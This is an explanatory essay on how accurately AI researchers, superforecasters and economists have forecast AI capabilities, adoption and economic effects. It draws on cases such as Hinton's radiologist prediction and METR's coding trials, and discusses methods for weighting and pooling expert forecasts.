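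The formula for the effective number of independent opinions also applies to questions. If a forecaster's errors on the XPT's four AI outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the four count as only 1.6 independent questions. With the same correlation, a hundred AI questions would count as about two.

A group can therefore forecast most accurately without any skill. Suppose an AI's score on each of four tests depends on how fast AI improves that year and how hard the test is. A group of enthusiasts knows nothing about the tests and predicts 70 percent for all of them, as it does every year. A careful group knows exactly how the tests differ in difficulty but can't tell whether AI will improve quickly or slowly that year, so for each test it predicts the midpoint between the fast-year and slow-year scores.

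| Test | Enthusiasts' forecast | Careful group's forecast | Score in a fast year | Score in a slow year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| D | 70% | 45% | 60% | 30% |

The enthusiasts are closer than the careful group on every test in a fast year, with an average error of 7.5 points, and further away on every test in a slow year, with an average error of 30. The careful group's average error is 15 points in both. Another forty tests like these would make either group's win look more impressive without making it better evidence. Only a record that included both kinds of year would show the careful group's knowledge. If half the years were fast, its average error would be 15 points and the enthusiasts' would be 18.75.

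AI progress has mostly been fast since 2021. The AI experts in the XPT may have resembled either the careful group or the enthusiasts, and four related outcomes aren't enough to tell which.

Questions about other subjects help a little, but the result then depends on which questions are included. Open Philanthropy (2023) scored a Metaculus tournament on AI in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not biased in either direction, but forecasters had expected too little progress on AI tests and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The tests were probably a better guide to AI itself than the computing questions, some of which were about supercomputers that mostly do other work.

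### Telling skill from a lean

A forecaster who understands the technology should know which abilities will come first, even if the general pace is a surprise. The 2022 ESPAI respondents did badly on this test, with a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected milestones and the order in which AI reached them. The 2016 respondents were well calibrated overall, but Planned Obsolescence points out that they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language and programming. These errors cancelled out, so a simple count of early and late forecasts would not show them.

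Skilled forecasters should also change their minds at the right time. Steinhardt did so after 2021 and Todd during 2025, but superforecasters can do it too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than experts did. If AI progress now slows down, the superforecasters may turn out to have expected too much, and the caution that has hurt the experts' scores so far will look wise.

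Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the XPT, people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of the coming century. On a question that will be settled in 2030, the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 percent. If he does, the experts will again have the better score, although they also thought it very unlikely.

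## Who has forecast AI's use and economic effects more accurately

Insiders could underestimate how well AI will do on tests and still overestimate what it will do in hospitals, on roads and in offices. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI researchers understand the technology but not how it spreads, we should expect this pattern. Far fewer forecasts about AI's use have reached their target dates than forecasts about its test scores, and the most famous of those about use concerns radiologists.

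### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). He said it might take ten years at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

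The economist Gans was in the room and found Hinton's argument compelling. He recalls no pushback from anyone there, including Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers who shared the stage with Hinton.

Ten years later, the United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists than it did then. At the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system, their number had grown by 55 percent by 2025, to more than 400. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Gans cites average pay of $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015, though consumer prices also rose by about a third in that decade. (Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a higher figure, $571,000, from the medical website Medscape.)

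Anyone who took Hinton's advice gave up a well-paid career in a field short of staff. Many students ignored it. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* reports that the number of US medical students choosing diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024. Hospitals are also short of the technologists who take the scans. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than expected for a labour market of its size.

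Hinton was wrong about how soon the technology would be ready, as well as about the jobs. US regulators have approved more than 1,000 AI tools for medicine, about three quarters of them for radiology. Most detect a single problem in a single type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work.

The forecast about jobs would have been wrong even if the tools had been better, because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. If AI had halved the time spent on diagnosis, each radiologist could have handled 20 percent more cases. But US caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, so hospitals would still have needed about 4 percent more radiologists. If AI did all the diagnosis, caseloads would have to grow by 50 percent to keep every radiologist employed.

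Payment rules also protect the jobs of doctors who read scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. A forecaster could have known exactly how good the software would become and still missed the effect of these rules.

In 2025 Hinton told Lohr that he had stated his prediction too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he was "way early because I didn't understand enough". He hadn't foreseen that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

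Hinton also hadn't known what radiologists do. His idea of the job came from a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. "He was my model for radiologist," Hinton said. This is an unusually clear case of a social circle distorting a forecast, though it did so by giving Hinton only one example of the profession, not by making him too excited about AI.

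People closer to radiologists' work forecast more accurately. Matthew Callstrom, who chairs radiology at the Mayo Clinic, says he and his colleagues doubted the prediction at the time because they knew how much the job involved. But he was recalling this in 2025, when the prediction had become easy to doubt. Gans has better evidence, because he and his co-authors looked into what radiologists do and published their conclusions in a book, *Prediction Machines*. *Prediction Machines* listed five tasks in medical imaging that people would keep in the short and medium term, including overriding the software when they knew something it didn't, but left open whether radiologists would do those tasks.

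### Dates for self-driving cars

Company leaders have repeatedly named dates for self-driving cars and missed them. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence when he was old enough to get one. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. In July 2025 he thought Tesla's service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, but by then it covered only Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

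Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. It provided about 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024, 250,000 by April 2025 and 400,000 by early 2026. The leaders' forecasts were years too early, but anyone who concluded from their failures that driverless taxis would never see much use was also wrong.

The need for permits and public trust slowed the companies down, but for most of the period the cars also couldn't drive safely enough without a person at the wheel. These errors therefore don't show that insiders understood the technology and misjudged only its spread. All three men also led companies or projects that depended on enthusiasm for driverless cars, so their public dates are a poor guide to what engineers expected in private.

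### A trial in which everyone expected a speed-up

A controlled experiment avoids the problem of picking famous mistakes. METR, which tests AI systems, ran one on AI coding tools and collected forecasts before anyone knew the result. It recruited 16 programmers who worked on large, well-known software projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the programmers had five years' experience on their own project, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

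The programmers listed real jobs from their work, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each job. Because the programmers defined the jobs first, they couldn't pick easier ones for AI. They completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each, and earned $150 an hour. Most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available.

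The researchers also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result. The machine-learning group included academics and people from leading AI companies. All the forecasters received detailed information about the trial and could earn up to $50, or $100 for some, for accurate forecasts.

| | Change in time with AI | A two-hour job would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 73 minutes |
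| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 143 minutes |

The programmers, machine-learning experts and economists all got the direction of AI's effect wrong. The machine-learning experts overestimated what AI would do in a real workplace, as critics of insiders would expect, but the economists made almost the same error. Knowing the work helped a little, since the programmers were off by 43 percentage points and the other two groups by 57 and 58.

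The programmers' estimate after the trial is more worrying, because they still believed that AI had saved them time after many hours with the tools. They misjudged AI's contribution even though they were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. Staff at AI companies often cite their own experience with unreleased models as a reason for short timelines, and this result suggests that such experience can mislead people about how much a tool helps them.

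Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when they would have been better off without it. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.

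These results don't show that AI slowed down programmers in general in early 2025. The researchers warn that people working on new or unfamiliar projects may have gained a lot. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study had only 16 programmers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent more time.

### What later measurements found

The tools improved so quickly that METR soon had trouble repeating the experiment. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new ones took 4 percent less, with a confidence interval that also included a slowdown.

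These figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some jobs in case they had to do them without AI. One said he avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some programmers from taking part.

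Suppose a programmer has ten equally long jobs. AI halves the time needed for five of them and saves nothing on the other five, so it saves 25 percent overall. If the programmer submits all five jobs where AI doesn't help but only two where it does, the measured saving in the trial will be 14 percent. METR called its results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

Other methods avoid this problem but have problems of their own. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff did with an AI coding agent in January and used a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, which it thinks was substantially lower.

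One reason for the difference is that people use AI to take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may not matter much to the project. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value of their work without AI.

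METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that they are more careful because they remember how badly programmers misjudged themselves in the first trial, but it admits they may have overcorrected. If so, a circle of people who work closely with AI have influenced each other towards expecting too little from it.

By November 2026, METR was comparing AI models with each other instead of with no AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the better model alone.

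The effect on a whole company is harder to measure. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. People at an AI company can't be very sure how AI will affect a law firm when it is this hard to measure how much AI has sped up their own work.

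The machine-learning experts who forecast a 38 percent cut in time for the first trial may have been a year or so early. A cut of that size means working about 1.6 times as fast, which many programmers may have achieved by 2026. Being a year early would still matter to a firm that cut staff in early 2025, but it is a much smaller error than Hinton's.

### When forecasters expected too little

The outsiders' forecasts were too low on some questions about AI use. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The total had reached $100 billion by July.

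Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, underestimated AI companies' revenue. Its scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

Revenue is better evidence of diffusion than a count of users, because firms don't usually keep paying for something they never use. But it doesn't show how much more those firms produce. It is also still small next to the economy. Even if all $100 billion came from American customers, it would equal about a third of 1 percent of US output.

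Use at work also grew faster than expected. Most forecasters on the LEAP panel thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. That was roughly the level a year earlier, so they expected hardly any growth. The actual figure was 5.7 percent.

AI use would have to grow by about 26 percent a year from the end of 2025 to reach the 18 percent that LEAP's median expert expects in 2030. If it kept growing by 42 percent a year, as it did between late 2024 and the end of 2025, it would reach about 33 percent. One year is too short to establish a trend, and the firms keenest on AI have probably adopted it already. Still, the first result isn't evidence that the experts overestimated how quickly AI would spread.

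Greater use of AI doesn't mean that it can do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. A company could use such a model a lot and still need all its staff.

### Jobs and growth so far

By October 2026, AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment. Most forecasters had expected this, including Todd, who wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. This also fits the modest growth forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected.

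This success is less impressive than it sounds, because at this level of use we should expect national statistics to show little effect even if AI greatly helps the people who use it. If AI halved the time needed for 5.7 percent of all work, output per hour would rise by about 3 percent. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is 1 percent a year, which economists would struggle to separate from other influences on growth. The statistics also can't rule out that some workers have already suffered, since a fall in hiring for one kind of junior job can be too small to see in a national average.

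The boldest predictions about jobs haven't failed yet either. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, or by 2030. His unemployment forecast from the same month and the prediction Musk endorsed about AI and robots replacing all jobs also run until 2030. Amodei has more recently said that AI may also change and expand some kinds of work, so he may be less confident than he was.

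Some companies, including Snap and Block, have cited AI when laying off thousands of people. This is weak evidence for Amodei's forecast, because a company that needs to cut costs may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Its announcement would look much the same whether or not AI could do the work.

As with cultured meat, scoring forecasts early puts predictions of dramatic change at a disadvantage. If unemployment jumps in 2029, people who predicted no change will have been right about 2026 through 2028 but will have missed the most important year.

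### Whether insiders are worse at forecasting use

Limited evidence suggests that insiders make larger errors about AI's use than about its capabilities. It comes mainly from forecasts about radiologists and self-driving cars, which famous people got wrong by years, and from a trial with 16 programmers. People still talk about the radiology and self-driving forecasts because they were wrong. Hinton made this point in the Big Technology interview, where he recalled his prediction as just a remark in a lecture that "people picked up on".

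The errors about capability may even be larger when measured in years. The AI researchers expected a famous open mathematics problem to be solved in about 2054, which was 28 years too late. The latest date in Hinton's prediction passed only in 2026, and nobody yet knows how many more years it will take before AI reads nearly all scans.

AI researchers have mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests since 2021, whereas Hinton and the leaders of self-driving companies overestimated how much AI would change the world. But those overestimates date mostly from 2015 to 2019, when AI was much weaker and covered few tasks. In the newer results on AI revenue and use at work, the forecasts were too low.

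It is also unclear whether outsiders do better. Of these cases, only the coding trial scored AI experts and economists separately on the same question, and the two groups tied. The most accurate forecasts about radiology came from people who knew the hospital, and the least wrong forecasts in the trial came from people who knew the code. Someone who does a particular job may therefore be a better source for forecasts about it than either an AI researcher or an economist. But the programmers wrongly thought AI had made them faster, so even these workers' estimates need to be checked against measured times.

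## How much weight to give AI researchers' forecasts

An official who needs one estimate from conflicting AI forecasts can trust the people closest to the work or those with the best forecasting records. They can also average all the forecasts, give more weight to people who did best on test questions, or ignore opinions and extend past trends. Each method would have worked well on some now-settled questions and badly on others.

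### Choosing whom to trust

AI researchers see new models first, and the XPT's AI experts assigned higher probabilities than its superforecasters to the progress that followed. That is a good reason to defer to people close to the work. But the people who know most about an AI company's plans usually work there and may benefit if others believe in those plans.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman notes in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen better drugs to study, so this doesn't prove bias, but someone who read only company-funded reports would have seen few unfavourable conclusions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.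 However, independent institutions would learn about new models later.

Superforecasters have less at stake and a proven record, but that record is mostly on geopolitics, and they have underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. Hiring a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions.

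These systems can build a track record very quickly. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that a new system gets a preliminary ranking once at least 225 questions have known answers, usually about ten days after it enters. Nobody can build a track record on AGI timelines that way. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how far the systems' success carries over to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Many questions about AI's effects are also conditional.

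### Averaging people or extending trends

Averaging everyone's forecasts avoids the need to choose between forecasters, and the median forecast in the XPT was much more accurate than a typical participant's. But the result depends on who is in the pool. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting bots with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. It would be harder to pick the ten best AI researchers, because a busy researcher answers far fewer test questions than a bot can.

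The way forecasts are combined also matters. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, because a few very high guesses raised it. When the researchers instead combined each expert's whole range of possible answers and took the median, they got a figure close to 200.

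Averaging the ends of people's ranges can be just as misleading. If one forecaster is 90 percent sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2034, and another is 90 percent sure it will arrive between 2060 and 2080, averaging the ends gives 2044 to 2057, which both forecasters think unlikely. A planner would do better to keep both ranges and prepare for both an early and a late arrival.

Social circles and shares in AI companies don't bias a trend itself, and hardly anyone in the XPT beat forecasts made by extending one. But a person still has to choose the trend and the starting point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes how this choice went wrong for the bullish group who forecast 2025 test scores well. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, but the actual figure was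 $30.4 billion.

Many of the forecasters had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and they started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. Even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. People who read the same charts may also choose the same trend to extrapolate, so this method doesn't fully escape the influence of a social circle.

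### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, weights experts by how well they answer test questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, tested experts on past changes in food prices and then asked them about future changes. The experts answered confidentially, which made it harder for them to influence each other.

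For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5 percent chance of being below the first, a 50 percent chance of being below the second and a 95 percent chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall in the lowest bin, nine in each of the two middle bins and one in the highest.

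The calibration score measures how easily luck could explain an expert's departure from that pattern. If N is the number of questions, s the share of true answers that fell in a bin and p the share that should have, the organiser adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four bins and multiplies the total by 2N. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance, according to a standard statistical test (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). Here is a hypothetical example with two experts:

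| | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Nadia | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Leo | 1 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 0.003 |

The true answer was above Leo's range six times, when that should have happened about once. Anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so experts also get an information score, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Even if Leo's information score were twice Nadia's and there were no cut-off, Nadia would get about 95 times his weight.

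Experts differ a lot in calibration, so such large differences in weight are less harsh than they may seem. Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three quarters of the experts failed a calibration test at the usual 5 percent level. To check whether the differences between experts were just luck, they shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with a random mixture of everyone's answers. The real panel's average calibration beat 95 percent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

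They also set the weights using about 80 percent of the test questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted forecast scored better than an equal-weight forecast in 42 of the 49 studies. Its ranges were narrower but slightly less well calibrated.

Much of the benefit came from combining experts' full ranges, even with equal weights. The simple average of their middle estimates typically had 1.46 times the error of a forecast that combined everyone's full range equally, and 1.65 times the error of the weighted forecast. Someone without time to write test questions can therefore gain a lot just by asking AI researchers for ranges instead of a single date.

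*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports some evidence that the scores reflect expertise. Teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions. The paper also criticises an earlier comparison, in which Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, because the researchers judged the results by the method's own formula and on the same questions that set the weights. The newer test uses separate questions but the same formula.

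### Why it is hard to score AI experts this way

Cooke's method needs more test questions than most AI researchers would want to answer. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites one estimate that it takes 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. With few questions, the experts' weights can depend heavily on which ones are used. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with different sets of 13 questions, eight experts got some weight at least once, and seven of those had weights ranging from zero to 100%, depending on the set.

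Many AI questions also share a cause, so Leo's six surprises may have had a single cause. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the usual formula scores experts too harshly when questions are related in this way. In simulations, the formula wrongly rejected up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 percent. In three studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

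If Leo's 20 questions carried only as much information as ten independent ones, Calleo's simplest correction would raise his calibration score from 0.003 to about 0.08, so the same answers would look doubtful rather than hopeless. Under Calleo's assumptions, if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions carries at most about as much information as 15 independent ones.

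Staff at AI companies may also already know the answers to forecasting questions. A question about next month's test scores may test only the memory of an engineer who has seen the results, while it would test a professor's forecasting skill. The organiser could ask about other companies' models instead, but those questions would not draw on the inside access that makes the engineer worth asking.

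### Pooling 200 staff and 40 superforecasters

In a hypothetical survey, 200 AI company staff and 40 superforecasters estimate the probability that AI will pass a demanding test by 2028. The staff's average is 60 percent and the superforecasters' is 20 percent. If everyone counts equally, the combined forecast is (200 × 60 + 40 × 20) / 240, or 53 percent. It is this close to the staff's average only because the survey included five times as many of them.

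Suppose the staff's errors have a correlation of 0.3, because they use the same models and talk to each other, and the superforecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for the effective number of independent opinions, the staff count as about 3.3 independent opinions and the superforecasters as about 8.2. Weighting the two groups by these numbers lowers the combined forecast to 31.5 percent.

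This calculation assumes that a typical staff member and a typical superforecaster are equally accurate, and that the two groups' errors are unrelated. If inside knowledge halved the variance of the staff's errors, each staff member should count twice as much, and the forecast would rise to 38 percent.

It also assumes that each group's errors scatter evenly around the truth. But superforecasters have mostly expected too little progress on AI tests, so their 20 percent is probably too low for a question like this. One way to adjust it is to change the odds. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, and doubling them gives 2 to 4, or 33 percent. The table starts from equal accuracy again and shows what different corrections would do:

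| Correction | Staff | Superforecasters | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, everyone counts equally | 60% | 20% | 53% |
| Correlation only | 60% | 20% | 31.5% |
| Correlation, and superforecasters' odds doubled | 60% | 33% | 41% |
| The same, with staff's odds also doubled | 75% | 33% | 45% |
| The same, with staff's odds halved instead | 43% | 33% | 36% |

Correcting for correlation can't remove a bias that both groups share, because it changes only how much weight each group's forecast gets. If one group forecasts 20 percent and the other 60 percent, every weighted average lies between those two numbers, even if the right answer is 80 percent.

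The right size of the correction for a lean is hard to estimate. On the four AI outcomes in the XPT, the superforecasters would have had to triple their odds just to match the experts' average, and the experts' forecasts were also too low. Doubling the superforecasters' odds therefore looks cautious, but the same correction would have worsened their predictions about hydrogen and carbon capture.

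Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. By spring 2026, the superforecasters in LEAP expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks earlier than the experts did, so doubling the superforecasters' odds might correct a mistake they had already fixed. A correction should be based on recent forecasts on similar questions, and should be smaller when there are few of them. For ordinary staff at AI companies, even the direction of the correction is uncertain, because they could resemble either the AI experts in the XPT, who expected too little progress, or company leaders, whom Todd found slightly too optimistic.

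### One person, several weights

Giving AI researchers' forecasts the same weight on every subject would be a mistake, because the same people can be right about one subject and wrong in opposite directions about two others. The bullish forecasters whom Epoch AI reviewed were close on most test scores but predicted about half the actual revenue. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6 percent did. Lowering all their forecasts to correct for enthusiasm would have improved the forecast of public concern but made the revenue forecast worse.

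For next year's capabilities, AI researchers' views should probably get more weight than anyone else's, especially if they have seen unreleased models. But whether most hospitals will use an AI tool depends on more than its capabilities. Suppose a researcher is 80 percent sure that a tool for reading scans will work well by 2030. A specialist in health regulation gives it a 50 percent chance of approval and insurance payment if it works, and hospital managers give a 40 percent chance that most hospitals will then use it. Even if the researcher's 80 percent is sound, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

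AI researchers and economists can also each supply part of a forecast of national growth. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year if AI progress was rapid, about one point more than otherwise. If an AI researcher thinks rapid progress is 60 percent likely, combining that probability with the economists' estimates gives 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 2.5, or about 3.1 percent a year.

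This division of labour can fail when economists and researchers interpret the same scenario differently. An economist who reads a description of "rapid progress" may picture a better office assistant, while the researcher who wrote it has in mind a system that can run a laboratory. Combining their forecasts would then mix estimates about different futures. It would be better for them to discuss the scenario before giving their forecasts separately.

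### When friends repeat one opinion

Anyone who asks several people about AGI timelines risks counting the same opinion more than once. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspects that only a small fraction of the people who give a timeline have worked one out for themselves. If so, views that people treat as independent may all come from the same ten or so people. Clarke didn't measure this, but the resulting error could be large.

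Suppose someone thinks AGI by 2030 is 20 percent likely, then meets five engineers who all expect it. If the engineers reached that view independently, and each one's view was strong enough evidence to double the odds, the five together would raise the probability to 89 percent. If all five got the view from the same podcast, the odds should double only once, raising the probability to 33 percent. The engineers could be equally sincere and confident in both cases.

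According to Goldman, once someone knows that one expert believes a claim, another person's agreement is further evidence only if that person would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's blind followers add no evidence because they would agree either way. Someone who listens to the guru's reasons, looks for objections the guru missed and finds that those objections fail can add evidence, even though the idea came from the guru. Friends' opinions about AGI can therefore each add evidence if the friends check each other's arguments.

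Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group. *When experts disagree* (2006) replies that his principle about non-independent opinions doesn't always hold. It may fail when people choose carefully whom to follow. If fifty people have compared forecasters' past accuracy and all follow the same one, an outsider who hasn't done the comparison learns that this forecaster is probably good. But the outsider shouldn't also count the fifty followers' forecasts of AGI as separate evidence.

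Friends can also repeat an opinion back to the person who started it. If Ana tells Ben that AGI is likely by 2030, Ben tells Carla, and Carla later mentions it to Ana as something people are saying, Ana may become more confident because of her own remark. Clarke worries that timelines become overconfident in this way. A simple remedy is to give two dates, one based on your own reasoning and one that also considers other people's views, and to say whose views you considered. An outsider can then average the dates people reached on their own without counting anyone's opinion twice.

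Formal forecasts can have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they think agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But these methods may not be fully independent, because people who bet on prediction markets can read the surveys and the models first. If all three moved earlier after the same AI model was released, together they are better evidence than one method alone, but weaker evidence than three independent methods would be.

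### What makes an insider's forecast credible

Most people can't check an AI researcher's technical claims, but they can check whether a forecast is specific enough to test. "AGI is coming sooner than people think" can hardly be wrong. A testable forecast would be "I give a 70 percent chance that by the end of 2027 an AI will finish most week-long software jobs on a named test, because the length of job AI can manage has doubled every six months. If there is no doubling by June, I'll go down to 40 percent." An outsider can check that trend and, in 2028, the result. A researcher who gives this much detail also seems more likely to have thought the forecast through independently, since people rarely pass on that much detail in casual conversation.

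Watching an expert debate a critic can also help people judge a forecast. Goldman suggests noticing whether one expert keeps answering the other's objections while the other has no reply, which a listener can do without following every technical point. But he warns that quick, smooth answers may come from practice at speaking instead of knowledge of the subject. Company heads get a lot of that practice, so their fluency is weaker evidence that they know the subject.

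The width of a forecast's range also helps in judging how much weight to give it. In late 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence in people who expected mass unemployment and in people who thought AI was a fad. A researcher who gives a two-year range for AGI should therefore have a very good reason.

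Sometimes an outsider can catch a careless forecast straight away. Epoch AI found that some people predicted scores above the estimated maximum for a machine-learning test, even though that estimate was available in the survey's background notes. These forecasters may have disagreed with the estimate, but more likely they hadn't looked at it.

A forecaster's track record is the best guide to how much weight to give their forecasts if it covers many similar questions, since one famous success may be luck. It also helps to see every forecast the person made, with dates, not only those they like to mention.

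An insider's forecast is more believable when they have nothing to gain from it, and even more so when it could hurt them. If the head of an AI company says that its next model will disappoint, investors should probably listen. Most insiders have some stake in their forecasts, though, and Goldman points out that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to notice, since asking a second expert won't reveal it. Outsiders can find out about an insider's salary and shares fairly easily, but the wish to agree with friends is much harder to see, which is one more reason to prefer forecasts that someone can score later.
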